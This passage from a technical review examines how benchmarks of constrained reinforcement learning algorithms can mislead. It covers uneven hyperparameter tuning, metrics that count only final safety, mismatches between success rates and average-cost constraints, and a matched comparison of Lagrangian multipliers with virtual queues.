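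The log barrier may also have been at a disadvantage. Belouadah and colleagues chose different values of CSPO's α for locomotion and navigation, but list only one penalty factor for IPO across all nine tasks. Liu and colleagues had recommended searching for a suitable t on each task. However, CSPO's safety does not seem to depend on careful tuning of α, since it stayed about as safe under an adaptive rule that sets α from the size of the violation. That rule did not consistently improve the reward.

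Girstl and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their grid world. They tuned SafeDSR but ran the OmniSafe algorithms with default settings, which were not chosen for a small grid with four actions.

### What the benchmarks count

Final return and cost measure only whether the final policy meets the constraints, which Milosevic and colleagues call safe convergence. An algorithm can score well on both even if it violated the constraints for most of training.

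In the CSPO experiments, Belouadah and colleagues measure violation frequency only after the first 30 percent of training. This excludes the first 3 million steps, when a multiplier that starts near zero has to rise for the first time. They also report it only for methods with multipliers, so the results don't show whether IPO or C-TRPO spent fewer epochs over the limit. For C-TRPO, the cost regret in its original experiments remains the better evidence.

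Benchmark results also depend on whether the metric matches the constraint an algorithm is designed to satisfy. Girstl and colleagues calculate a success rate that counts every episode over the budget as a failure, although most of the algorithms they tested limit only the average cost. Sauté RL is at a disadvantage when a benchmark reports average cost, because it gives up reward to satisfy a stricter constraint than the benchmark measures.

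A fairer test would keep everything fixed except how the algorithm handles the constraint. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) did this for simulated radio networks, where each base station has an energy budget and each user can switch stations only a limited number of times. It compared multipliers that change between episodes with virtual queues, which raise the penalty for using a resource within an episode as the agents overuse it. Both versions used the same agents and learning algorithm, and at deployment both blocked any action that would exceed a budget.

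The queues nearly reached their final performance after a single training episode, while the multipliers needed more training. When budgets were tight, however, the queue prices rose too late and the agents spent their budgets too early. Rescaling the prices removed much of the queues' disadvantage, so the result depended on how prices were scaled, even in a matched comparison.
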